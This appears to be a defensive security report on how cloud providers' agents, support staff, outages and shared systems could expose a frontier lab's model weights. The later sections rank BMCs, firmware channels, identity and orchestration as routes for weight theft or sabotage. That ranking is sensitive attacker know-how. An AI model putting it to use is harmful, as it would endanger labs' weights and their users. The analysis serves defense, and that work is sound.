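Some of the provider's code runs inside the operating system that the lab rents. According to AWS, AI customers commonly install agents for health monitoring, performance data and application credentials. Azure uses virtual machine extensions, small programs that it can install on a customer's machine to collect logs or change settings. These agents and extensions often run as root, which gives them full control of the operating system.

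Extensions also let the control plane run code inside a machine, so anyone with sufficient rights over a lab's Azure account may be able to install one. Setting up a new machine can also depend on extensions, and a fault in the extension system contributed to an Azure outage in February 2026.

The best-known case of a flawed agent dates from September 2021, when the security company Wiz disclosed four flaws, which it named OMIGOD, in Open Management Infrastructure (OMI). Azure installed this agent on Linux virtual machines when a customer turned on certain services, such as log collection. Wiz's *"Secret" Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021) reports that most customers had never heard of OMI and that more than 65% of a small sample of customers' Azure accounts were at risk.

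The worst flaw, which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, made OMI treat requests without login information as coming from root. The other three let someone with limited access to a machine gain full control of it. An intruder with root access could read the machine's files and use its managed identity to request access tokens.

Remote attack was possible in fewer cases than the score suggests. Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021) says the worst flaw affects only management tools that let OMI accept remote commands. Wiz also found that most Azure services didn't expose OMI to the network.

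Microsoft released the fix on September 14, but a day later Wiz found that Azure was still installing vulnerable versions on new machines. By September 17, criminals were trying to exploit the flaw. Microsoft then updated many of the extensions itself, but some customers had to update theirs by hand. Customers who didn't know the agent was there could hardly plan for that.

No public evidence connects OMI to an AI cluster, and a lab that builds its own machine images would probably notice an unexpected agent today. Some provider code is harder to avoid. A Trainium server needs AWS's driver, the software that lets the operating system control the chip. AWS also supplies ready-made images with drivers for AI chips. Attestation wouldn't reveal that a driver was already malicious when the lab added it to its image.

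Wiz later found a weakness in how AWS built some of its own software, which it described in *CodeBreach* (January 2026). Four of AWS's public code repositories used CodeBuild, an AWS service that compiles and tests code automatically, with a filter meant to allow builds only for approved contributors. The filter also accepted any longer account number that contained an approved one.

Wiz used the mistake to obtain a credential with full control of the repository for AWS's JavaScript software development kit (SDK). Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments include this kit. The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, also includes it. Malicious code in the Console might have been able to act with the rights of any administrator who logged in, including one with control of an EKS cluster. Wiz stopped before testing whether altered code would have reached a release.

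AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours of Wiz's report in August 2025. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to the settings of the four projects, not to CodeBuild itself. AWS searched its logs and found that nobody else had exploited the mistake. It also found no similar settings in its other open-source repositories.

An attacker had already used a related weakness in July 2025, stealing a credential from an AWS build and adding malicious code to Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor. According to Wiz, the code reached users' computers but failed because of a typing error. AWS (2025) confirmed that the stolen credential also gave access to the repository for its .NET development kit.

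Both incidents involved developer tools, not the agents or drivers on AI servers. AWS may build agents and drivers under stricter rules, but a lab that installs their updates automatically depends on those rules. The lab could instead stage the updates itself, as providers do with firmware.

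## When can the provider's staff and support tools reach a customer's systems?

Software can restart a faulty server or swap in a spare, but some faults need a person. A support engineer may then ask for logs, temporary access or a copy of the server's memory, and a technician may open the server and take a part away.

### From support ticket to scrapped part

Suppose one accelerator in a rented Azure server keeps dropping out of a job, and restarting it doesn't help. A standard support case might go like this, although a customer as large as OpenAI probably has its own contacts at Microsoft:

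1. An engineer at the lab opens a ticket and describes the fault. Microsoft also lets the engineer attach a file, such as a log or a browser trace, which records the traffic between a browser and a website.
2. Support staff look at the information Microsoft uses in every case, including the customer's configurations, recent changes and network layout.
3. If the lab consents, they can also read the machine's logs and take screenshots of its console. This access is read-only and ends when the case closes.
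4. For some faults, the lab can separately allow Microsoft to copy the machine's memory. Azure pauses the virtual machine for up to ten minutes and copies the memory dump to another server in the same data center.
5. If the standard tools aren't enough, an engineer requests temporary extra permissions.
6. If the hardware is at fault, a technician replaces the part and tests the server. The provider then wipes or destroys the old part, or returns it to its manufacturer.

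The table shows where weights or credentials could be in this material. Most of the entries are inferences from what each item normally contains.

| Item | Could it contain weights? | Could it contain credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket and attachments | Unlikely | Yes, especially in browser traces |
| Configuration and network layout | No | Normally not, but they would help an intruder plan an attack |
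| Logs and console screenshots | Unlikely | Yes, if a program prints them |
| Dump of main memory | Yes, if the server was loading or saving weights | Very likely |
| Captured network packets | Yes, in pieces, if the traffic is unencrypted | Possibly |
| Failed drive | Yes, if it held checkpoints, though perhaps encrypted | Possibly |
| Failed accelerator | Not for long after it loses power | Unlikely |
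| Failed server board | Unlikely | Yes, in the BMC's flash chip |

A memory dump is the most sensitive item. Microsoft says the copy stays within Azure's "secure boundary", but it is still a second copy that needs protection. Microsoft's leading theory of how the key was stolen in Storm-0558 also involved a crash dump. It is unclear whether Azure's memory dumps work on AI servers, because virtual machines with directly attached GPUs often can't save their state in the way the dumps require.

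Azure also collects dumps from its own host machines to diagnose failures. Microsoft says it does this in real time so it can choose a precise repair instead of trying several. The dumps record the state of the operating system beneath the customer's virtual machine. It is unclear from Microsoft's description whether they can include fragments of the customer's memory.

Old parts leave data centers, as the dealer's listing of 19,200 used A100 GPUs showed. AWS says no electronic storage media leave its data centers until staff have destroyed them or wiped them using methods in a NIST standard. The policy clearly covers drives, but it is less clear whether it covers the small flash chip that holds a BMC's accounts when AWS returns a faulty board to its maker.

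### Asking the customer first

With Customer Lockbox, Microsoft asks the customer for permission before one of its engineers gets direct access to the customer's data. An internal system first checks the scope of the request and how the engineer logged in, and may also require a manager's approval. The customer then approves or denies the request. According to Microsoft, approved access lasts only for the period stated in the request, and an unanswered request expires after four days. The service covers virtual machines, Azure Storage and Azure's managed Kubernetes, the parts of Azure a lab is most likely to use.

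Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis of the service, notes that a customer's administrator must turn Lockbox on for the whole identity tenant. Without it in Microsoft 365, the provider's engineers need only internal approval from Microsoft, according to guidance from ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency. Azure presumably works similarly.

Microsoft lists three situations in which its staff may see customer data without a Lockbox request: an emergency, such as a major outage or security incident; a legal demand; and accidental exposure. Its example of accidental exposure is a network engineer who captures packets while looking for a fault. Microsoft says such captures rarely contain meaningful quantities of customer data. That may be true of ordinary cloud traffic, but traffic between racks in a training cluster can include parts of the model's weights, often unencrypted.

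Lockbox also depends on the identity system. The approver is usually an owner of the Azure subscription or a global administrator, so an intruder who could impersonate one might approve a request. Lockbox applies only to requests for direct access to data, so an engineer who reinstalls a server's firmware through its BMC might never trigger it.

Google sells two similar controls. Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their data and why, and Access Approval lets customers approve or refuse access beforehand. The logs omit routine access by Google's automated programs and access that the law forbids Google to disclose. An intruder who took over an automated repair system might therefore not appear in the customer's log.

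### AWS's claim that nobody can log in

AWS says its EC2 servers have no such access to approve. It says even its most privileged operators can't log in to a server built on the Nitro System or read a customer's memory, and can only send a limited set of logged commands, none of which returns customer data. As a result, AWS can't debug some subtle faults on the affected server and has to reproduce them with the customer on separate test hardware. A lab would be wise to use dummy weights for those tests.

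The design may also limit what AWS's staff can do through a BMC. AWS describes the main Nitro card as the only gateway between a server and the EC2 control plane, and on servers that have a BMC, the Nitro cards have a private connection to it. Operators therefore probably send commands through Nitro and can't open the BMC's remote console themselves.

AWS makes this promise in its contract. Section 96 of the AWS service terms, last updated in May 2026, states that staff have no technical means to read, copy or change customer content on a Nitro server or an encrypted disk attached to it. Unlike Microsoft's Lockbox documentation, the section has no exceptions for emergencies or legal demands.

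The security company NCC Group reviewed the design of the Nitro System for AWS in late 2022 and early 2023. The French edition of its report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), covers seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a server and that AWS logs all use of the administrative commands. The reviewers found that the design fully supported all seven claims and had no alternative route in and no emergency procedure for switching off the protections.

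They also found that quotas limit how many servers an operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do only about as much damage as a small hardware failure. This protects ordinary customers well, but a single failed server can interrupt a training run. An operator who stayed within the quota might therefore still be able to disrupt a run repeatedly.

The review left out a good deal:

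- the Nitro cards and the software on them
- the hypervisor
- a general assessment of the services that control EC2
- the physical security of the data centers

Redford and Kuan relied on interviews and AWS's documents, tested no equipment, and said they couldn't confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. They also gave no assurance about later changes, whether voluntary or forced on AWS. The reviewers did affirm AWS's claims, as Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, but only for the design.

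AWS has since addressed one of these gaps. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart, and a 330,000-line machine-checked proof of its isolation. Wilson's slides don't specify whether Trainium servers use the engine, and they still list the 2023 review as the outside assessment of Nitro's claims.

### Does the promise cover accelerators and bare metal?

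The contract covers Nitro-based EC2 servers without excluding any type, so it should apply to virtual and bare-metal servers with accelerators. Bare-metal servers have no hypervisor, but the Nitro cards and security chip still sit between the customer's machine and AWS's systems. AWS says its operators can't access data that customers send to an AI accelerator or GPU. AWSInsider (2024) reported on AWS's security claims for AI and quoted the company on the importance of protecting model weights.

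NCC Group's review is weaker evidence for Rainier because it predates Trainium2 servers and covered AWS's administrative commands, not accelerators. Amazon also treats keeping its operators out and protecting traffic between accelerators as separate principles, and it credits Nitro only with keeping operators out.

Checkpoints may be a bigger gap. Section 96 covers servers and their attached encrypted disks, but not S3, where Anthropic probably keeps its checkpoints. AWS's list of services designed with no operator access includes EC2, managed Kubernetes and the service that stores encryption keys, but not S3. For S3, AWS points to encryption that it can't undo without the customer's authorization, so the protection of checkpoints stored there depends more on how Anthropic has set up its keys.

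AWS's support staff also use special roles in customers' accounts. AWS says these roles give no access to customer data, and a customer can disable them and see each use in its own logs.

### Digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, revealed that engineers in China had been helping maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. For nearly a decade, Microsoft had met this rule by hiring "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who typed commands for engineers abroad.

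An engineer in China would file a ticket, and an escort would pick it up and join the engineer on a video call. The engineer would describe the job and send commands, which the escort would paste into the government system. These systems held the department's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month.

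Many escorts couldn't judge what they were pasting. The contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. NIST advises that escorts for repairs on government premises be technically qualified, but Microsoft's arrangement didn't ensure this.

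ProPublica didn't find that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack. Microsoft told ProPublica that workers abroad had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems" and that an internal review checked their requests. Erickson said the escorts provided a recording and a witness, which could at least help investigators afterward. Another former manager pointed to the audit logs and considered the remaining risk minimal.

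Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. In August it still defended the practice, telling ProPublica that the sessions were "tightly monitored". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no foreign engineer should ever maintain the department's systems, but the department later told ProPublica that escorted work from abroad could be an acceptable risk, depending on the engineer's country. In September the Pentagon banned its technology suppliers from using staff in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

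These changes apply to government systems. No general citizenship rule covers commercial customers' systems, so Microsoft's engineers abroad may work on ordinary Azure systems without an escort, subject to the company's internal approvals. Microsoft has not disclosed where the engineers who support Fairwater are based. A lab that wanted to restrict where these engineers work would need to put the restriction in its contract, and anyone it appointed to watch a session would need to understand the commands being run.

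### Attacks through support systems

Intruders have also attacked support systems. In September and October 2023, an intruder opened files from 134 customers in the support system of Okta, which sells login systems to other companies. Some were browser traces that contained session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. The intruder used such tokens to take over sessions at five customers. Okta traced the break-in to a service account whose password an employee had probably saved in a personal Google account.

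One of the five was BeyondTrust, which makes software that help-desk staff use to view and control other people's computers. It reported the suspicious activity to Okta about two weeks before Okta shut the intruder out. In December 2024 BeyondTrust warned the US Treasury that intruders had stolen a key to the cloud version of its remote support service. The intruders used the key to get into Treasury employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the attack to a group backed by the Chinese government.

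Later cases followed both patterns. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents abroad to copy customers' data. That August, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat tool, to copy business records from hundreds of companies. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text of support cases stolen from it. In February 2026 attackers exploited a new critical flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software.

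None of these attacks is known to have reached an AI cluster. But a lab's engineer could easily attach a browser trace containing a live administrator session to an Azure ticket, since Microsoft's form accepts such files. The Treasury breach would be most relevant if the lab or the provider used a similar tool on cluster administrators' workstations.

### Repairs at a site with one customer

At the rates Meta reported for Llama 3 and for its later job on about 32,000 GPUs, 12,500 servers would have about 29 to 47 interruptions a day. If a quarter of them needed a new part, technicians would open roughly seven to twelve servers a day. A lab that had to approve each repair might soon start approving them without review.

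Engineers from the makers of the accelerators, network equipment and cooling systems may also work on site for months during construction and early operation. AWS gives each person access only to a particular layer of the data center, and only for a set time. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that staff escort visitors continuously. But a time limit gives less protection when the work lasts months, and an escort who doesn't know the hardware may not notice a technician connecting the wrong device.

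In an ordinary data center, a technician who handles a failed drive usually doesn't know whose data is on it. In a building reserved for one lab, the technician probably does, which makes the staff there more attractive targets for bribery or recruitment. But there are also fewer of them, so they are easier to vet. The provider could assign a fixed repair team to the site and destroy failed drives before they leave the building.

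Under AWS's standard terms, EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to the servers, so a lab that wanted to watch those repairs would have to negotiate for permission.

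## What do large cloud outages reveal about hidden dependence?

A lab can negotiate who repairs its servers, but repairs also depend on other parts of the provider's cloud, and the lab may not know which parts until they fail. During an AWS outage in October 2025, customers couldn't open or update support cases for almost three hours.

The best public evidence about hidden dependence comes from the reports that providers publish after large outages. AWS promises a report only after failures with broad and significant effects, and has listed 18 since 2011, so a fault confined to one customer's cluster might never appear. The accounts discussed here don't mention Project Rainier or Fairwater, so anything they suggest about those clusters is an inference.

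### An empty address record in Virginia

The AWS outage began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19, 2025, in the Northern Virginia Region. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use, lost its entry in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened:

1. A planning program regularly produces a new list of the addresses that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three independent copies of an updater program publish these lists.
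2. One updater checked that its list was newer than the published one, but then ran into unusual delays.
3. Meanwhile, another updater published a much newer list and started deleting old ones.
4. The slow updater, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the new list with its old one.
5. The faster updater's cleanup deleted that old list, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

The automatic system couldn't recover from this state, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. The failure had also broken some of the internal tools they needed. They restored the record by 2:25 AM, but EC2 took much longer to recover.

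EC2 keeps a lease on each of its physical servers, a temporary record that it renews through a status check every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually lapsed while DynamoDB was down, and EC2 doesn't start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the lease system, and every physical server had a lease again by 5:28 AM. The system that sends network settings to new servers then fell behind, so some new servers started without a working connection.

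AWS says server launches failed from 2:25 AM to 10:36 AM, a little over eight hours. Customers had difficulty launching servers for about 14 hours in total, including the periods of partial trouble before and after.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, which is what static stability is supposed to achieve. But if a physical server's lease had lapsed, EC2 couldn't process any change to the virtual servers on it until it had a new lease. AWS's examples include shutdowns and reboots from inside the operating system. A lab that restarted a server to clear a minor GPU fault might have had trouble bringing it back up.

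The outage also kept some customers in other Regions from signing in to the AWS Console for about an hour and a half, including those who used their account's root login. Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service, had a defect that made it call an identity interface in Virginia whichever Region it was running in, so some customers around the world couldn't run queries even if they kept all their data outside Virginia.

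### How long can a running cluster wait?

Redshift had a more serious problem in Virginia itself. Its servers were running, but some of their credentials expired and Redshift couldn't renew them. Its automation then tried to replace the servers, but EC2 couldn't launch new ones, so the affected clusters got stuck partway through the replacement and couldn't answer queries. At 6:45 AM, engineers stopped the automation from adding to the backlog of replacements. AWS didn't finish restoring these clusters until 4:05 AM on October 21, nearly 14 hours after the rest of the outage had ended.

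A rented AI cluster can also combine temporary credentials with software that automatically replaces servers. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, which Anthropic uses, had container launch failures and scaling delays in Virginia until 2:20 PM on October 20. AWS hasn't said which Region Rainier belongs to, so it is unclear whether these problems affected Anthropic's training.

The rate of hardware failure determines how much an outage like this would matter to a training run. Suppose a cluster has one node failure every 19 minutes, the rate that results from scaling up Meta's Llama 3 figures tenfold, and each failure takes a server out of service. In eight hours of failed launches, that gives:

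8 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 19 = about 25 failures

Without spares, the lab would be missing about 25 servers by the end of the eight-hour outage, or about 0.1% of the roughly 20,000 in a cluster of that size. But a job that needs every server would stop at the first failure, on average 19 minutes into the outage, and lose most of the eight hours. A job that can continue with fewer servers would slow down only slightly, though by more than 0.1% if it has to drop a whole group of GPUs for each fault.

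Keeping 25 spares would cover only about half of such outages, because the number of failures varies. If failures are independent, 38 spares would be enough 99% of the time. That is only about 0.2% of the servers, a small sacrifice compared with losing most of a working day on all of them.

The spares would have to be running already, with the right machine image, network settings and credentials, because the lab couldn't launch them through EC2 during this outage. Spares also protect mainly against faults that affect servers independently. If a service issued every server's credentials at the same time, they could all expire in the same hour, and no reasonable number of spares would be enough.

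### Azure's storage cleanup and the outage that followed

On February 2, 2026, a Microsoft job meant to improve security caused an Azure outage. The job turned off anonymous access to Microsoft's own storage accounts wherever Azure didn't need it. Because of a data synchronization problem, it also blocked anonymous access to accounts that were open on purpose. Those accounts held Azure's virtual machine extensions, so new machines could no longer download them.

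Microsoft had designed the job to run in one region at a time. But according to the final review in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a defect in the rollout's health checks let the wrong list of targets spread quickly across Azure's public regions. Customers had trouble creating and changing virtual machines, adding machines to existing groups and adding servers to managed Kubernetes clusters. The review doesn't report that running machines stopped, so most of them presumably carried on.

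According to the final review, this part of the outage began at 18:03 UTC and ended at about 00:30 UTC the next day. Microsoft's preliminary review had put the start at 19:46. Engineers disabled the job at 21:18 and then restored access region by region.

The repair then caused another failure. Many operations that had been waiting for the extensions resumed together, and at 00:08 UTC they overwhelmed the service behind managed identities in the East US region. Azure automatically redirected retries to West US, which overloaded the service there too. Until 06:05, customers in both regions had trouble obtaining managed identity tokens or changing resources that used them.

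This could have been worse for a training run than the original fault, because a running job doesn't usually need new extensions but may need new tokens to save its checkpoints. Whether a job in one of those regions would have failed depends on how long its existing tokens remained valid.

Retries can keep a service overloaded long after the original surge has passed. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If they all fail and each client retries three times, the service receives:

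80 × (1 + 3) = 320 requests a second

Doubling its capacity to 200 wouldn't be enough. Microsoft expanded the managed identity service twice with little effect. Its engineers then blocked all traffic, let the machines recover and gradually allowed requests back in. AWS similarly had to limit incoming work to restore its leases.

Automatic health checks can make an overload worse. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure of its Azure OpenAI service in Sweden on September 29, 2026. Traffic to an internal service rose to about 20 times its normal level, and the overloaded machines could no longer connect to their database, which was healthy. Their health check required that connection, so Azure kept restarting them, which left fewer machines to handle the traffic. The outage lasted almost six hours and ended soon after engineers changed the health check.

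A large AI cluster might also cause such a surge. If a job on 20,000 servers restarted after an outage, the servers could all request tokens and checkpoints within a few minutes, just as other customers' systems were recovering.

### Faulty data that passed through staged rollouts

A failure in Service Control, the system that checks quotas and other policies before accepting requests, caused a worldwide Google Cloud outage on June 12, 2025. Google had released new code for Service Control one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time, a policy was added with blank fields that the new code couldn't process. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the database copied the policy to every region within seconds because Google manages quotas globally. Service Control then crashed repeatedly in every region.

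According to a longer excerpt on Ventrata's status page, Google would have caught the mistake in staging if it had put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch for turning on new functions gradually. Without one, Google had to bypass the faulty quota check. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which reproduces Google's initial analysis, says the outage lasted three hours in total. All but one region recovered within two hours, and the last took longer because its policy database was overloaded.

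BTW Media reported that existing servers and data streams largely kept working, but customers struggled to inspect, change, scale or recover them. A training run could therefore have continued for a while, but its engineers might have had trouble repairing it through Google's interfaces.

Microsoft's staged rollout failed differently on October 29, 2025. The outage affected Azure Front Door, the network through which internet users reach Microsoft's services and many customers' applications. It lasted from 15:41 UTC to 00:05 UTC, according to Cambrionix's notice to its customers, *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted the Azure Portal, where customers manage their cloud resources.

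*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) gives Microsoft's account of the Front Door outage. A series of changes to a customer's settings, handled by two versions of the control plane, produced data incompatible with Front Door's servers. The data passed every stage of the rollout because the servers crashed only later, while cleaning up old settings. By then the rollout system had saved the faulty data as its "last known good" version, which it would normally have used to recover. Reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about four and a half hours.

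Microsoft's Front Door delivers traffic to applications, and these accounts don't report that the machines behind it stopped. A training job would probably have continued, but a lab that served a model through Front Door could have lost contact with its users. Microsoft has since moved some of its own critical services to a separate Front Door fleet that runs on day-old settings. Customers' changes used to spread worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes. Microsoft has slowed this to about 45 minutes, though it planned to speed it up again after adding more safeguards.

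A staged rollout also needs enough machines in its early stages to reveal a fault. In March 2026, a faulty settings update for GPT-5.2 on Azure passed the early stages because they contained too few copies of the model. Microsoft reports that the update then disrupted the model in seven regions for about 20 hours.

### Running systems that lost what they needed

Static stability can also end when a running machine restarts. On September 30, 2026, a temporary pause on updates to some of Azure's network gateways expired, and many of them began updating within a short time. After restarting, each had to request its configuration from a control plane service that an earlier change had slowed. For five hours and 45 minutes, customers in at least 33 regions had intermittent trouble managing Azure's networking services.

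Some customers also lost working connections through ExpressRoute, Azure's private link to a customer's own sites. ExpressRoute relies on redundant gateways, but Azure marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had their configuration and then updated the backup gateways, so in some cases neither could route traffic. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways loaded the last good configuration from their own storage and recovered. This worked because the local copies were still sound, unlike Front Door's saved version.

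A failure like this might not affect a job that runs within one site, but a lab that schedules its jobs from elsewhere could lose contact with its servers. OpenAI's earlier cluster had its servers in the company's own data center and its Kubernetes control plane in Azure, so it must have depended on some kind of link between the two.

Static stability offers little protection when the fault is in the network that the workload itself uses. In August 2026, optical fiber maintenance reduced network capacity between data centers in Google's Oregon region, and automatic rerouting failed to compensate. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the congestion disrupted management requests and running services for two hours and 22 minutes. Such a fault could disrupt a training run spread across several data centers even if every server was healthy.

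Dependence can also spread a failure past boundaries meant to contain it. When one of the three zones in Google's London region lost power in October 2026, some customers in the other two also had problems. Google Cloud attributes this partly to the sudden demand on those zones and partly to control planes that depended on components in the zone without power.

### The outage that reached the labs' office software

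The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 got far more attention than most of these outages, but it is weaker evidence about AI clusters. It lasted from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. It affected Exchange Online most, but also disrupted Teams and many other office services.

Microsoft first blamed a problem introduced during a network capacity upgrade, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gives the final explanation that a hidden Windows defect made Exchange Online's gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced the servers' capacity just as they received extra traffic from Teams and the North American workday peaked. The defect affected a configuration that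 standard Windows systems don't use.

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage. *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude had problems with their connectors to Microsoft 365. There is no public evidence that the outage stopped a training run. A lab that used Outlook or Teams to coordinate repairs might have responded more slowly to a fault in its cluster, but the cluster wouldn't need Exchange Online to keep running.

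### What can an outage prove?

The AWS outage showed that launching an EC2 server depended on DynamoDB. Someone who controlled DynamoDB might be able to make EC2 start a server of their choice by changing the lease records, or EC2 might reject the altered records. The outage doesn't show which would happen, because it involved missing data rather than false data.

Faulty changes that spread are better evidence of write access, the power to change a system. Google's policy and Front Door's settings reached servers around the world and crashed them. Someone able to submit the same kind of change could presumably have done at least as much damage on purpose. The table separates the two kinds of evidence.

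| Outage | Dependence | Write access |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | EC2 launches, and some sign-ins and Redshift queries in other Regions, needed services in Virginia | An automatic updater could remove a major service's address in one Region |
| Azure, February 2026 | New machines needed Microsoft's extension stores | One job could change access to Microsoft's storage accounts across Azure's public regions |
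| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Many management requests needed a working quota check | One policy change could reach every region within seconds |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | The Azure Portal and many customers' applications needed Front Door | One set of faulty settings could reach servers worldwide |
| Azure gateways, September 2026 | Restarted gateways needed a control plane service | The update system could restart gateways in at least 33 regions |
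| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors needed Microsoft 365 | No clear evidence |

Even where write access is clear, it may be narrow. Azure's cleanup job could change who was allowed to download extensions, but that doesn't show it could replace them with malicious ones. Replacing them would be much more dangerous, because many extensions run as root. The job also changed only Microsoft's own storage accounts, so the outage isn't evidence that it could have opened or closed a lab's checkpoint storage.

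Staged rollouts don't always limit write access, because people with the right permissions can sometimes skip the stages. Three weeks before the main Front Door outage, Microsoft's safeguards blocked another set of faulty data. Tiwari and colleagues write that engineers then bypassed the safeguards during a manual cleanup, which caused a smaller outage, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft says it has since closed this bypass.

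None of the outages shows that anyone could have read model weights. An attacker would need permission to read the lab's storage, or a way to run code on a server that had the weights or could fetch them. Removing an address, blocking requests or restarting a gateway provides neither. Outages are also a poor way to discover such access, because a provider's system could have permission to read a lab's checkpoints for years without causing a failure, and copying them usually doesn't interrupt anything.

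A training run that continues through an outage doesn't prove that the cluster is independent of the cloud provider. During the Virginia outage, customers' servers kept running normally on machines whose leases had lapsed, and a customer who didn't need to change anything might not have noticed. This ability to keep running when a dependency fails, called static stability, makes a cluster more reliable, but it also makes it harder to see what the cluster will need at its next restart.

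Separate clouds can fail at the same time because their operator made the same mistake in both. On December 8, 2025, customers of Azure Government and Azure in China had trouble managing resources in every region of those clouds. The two clouds are separate from each other and from Azure's public cloud, and each had its own key to the database that stores its authorization policies. But Microsoft had created both keys on the same day in February and had mistakenly left automatic replacement turned on for both. When each key's timer ran out, Azure's management service in that cloud lost access to the policies. Microsoft hadn't yet understood the failure in China well enough to prevent the one in Azure Government. Someone who stole one key presumably couldn't have used it in the other cloud, but having separate keys didn't protect against a mistake Microsoft had made with both.

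## Which shared systems expose model weights most?

A thief would look for a shared system that leads to a complete copy of the weights and is easy to take over. The table compares six kinds of system on a typical rented cluster where the provider also runs Kubernetes. The real attacks it lists used the same kind of access against other targets, and no public evidence shows that any of the intruders reached a frontier model's weights.

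| System | Read weights in memory | Read stored weights | Alter code | Stop work | What an attacker needs first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management network and BMCs | Host memory, on some designs | Unencrypted local disks | Yes, by changing what the server boots | Yes | A way into the management network, plus a login or a flaw | Real attacks on BMCs; research demonstrations of memory access |
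| Fabric managers | Perhaps, from copied traffic | No | Not directly | Yes | A way into the management network, plus a login or a flaw | Inference from the design and from disclosed flaws |
| Firmware channels | Yes, on some devices | Indirectly, with the server's credentials | Yes | Yes, perhaps permanently | Control of signing, building or rollout | Research demonstrations on single servers; inference for a whole fleet |
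| Identity | Not directly | Yes | Yes, through the control plane | Yes | A signing key, a flaw in token checks or an administrator's login | Real attacks on email; research demonstration of administrator takeover; inference for checkpoints |
| Orchestration | Yes, from inside a running job | Yes, with the job's credentials | Yes | Yes | The administrator role, or control of the provider's service or agents | Real attempts against one agent; research demonstrations; inference for AI clusters |
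| Support tools and staff | Main memory, if someone takes a dump | Sometimes | With extra permissions | Yes, usually a few servers at a time | A support account, a stolen session or a bribed employee | Real attacks on other companies; inference for AI clusters |

### Which system would a thief choose?

Shared identity systems expose model weights to theft the most, because an attacker with a single administrator's identity can open a complete checkpoint, whereas each server's memory usually holds only a slice of the model during training. The evidence is also strongest for this risk, and comes from Storm-0558 and Mollema's research.

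Orchestration is a close second, because its administrators can read whatever a running job can read. If it accepts the same login as the top-ranked system, an attacker may gain access to both at once. Orchestration would rank much lower for a lab that runs its own Kubernetes with separate logins.

BMCs rank third. Reading memory through one is difficult on newer hardware, but an intruder could restart the server from an altered disk image. If the provider's cloud still trusted that server, the altered software might obtain the server's usual credentials and fetch a whole checkpoint. This attack path is an inference, and attestation could block it. Memory access is a bigger concern on clusters that serve users, because one server with eight recent GPUs can hold an entire one-terabyte model.

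Firmware channels could give an attacker even more power than BMCs, over far more servers, but they rank fourth because taking over a signing or rollout system is much harder. Support ranks fifth, since most cases give access to only a few machines for a limited time. Fabric managers rank last because an attacker would have to collect the weights from network traffic and reassemble them.

The middle of this ranking depends on the provider. On Rainier, AWS's Nitro design probably makes both BMCs and support staff less useful to a thief than they would be on ordinary servers.

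### Does the order change for sabotage?

An attacker who wanted to alter a model secretly would rank firmware channels first, because signed malicious code can pass the start-up checks. Orchestration would come second, because an administrator can change the training program or container image for every server in a job. Identity would come third, because permission to write to storage would let the attacker replace a checkpoint.

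Management networks and fabric managers pose the greatest risk of disruption, although fabric managers rank last for weight theft. An attacker who controls either system could quickly cut off many servers without access to the weights. Orchestration and identity systems rank close behind, because an administrator could delete the servers through the provider's own interfaces.

### RAND's estimates from 2024

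RAND rated methods of stealing weights, not shared systems, so the second column below is only a rough match. Each score represents a range for the chance that one operation succeeds against one target. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

| Method | Closest system | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
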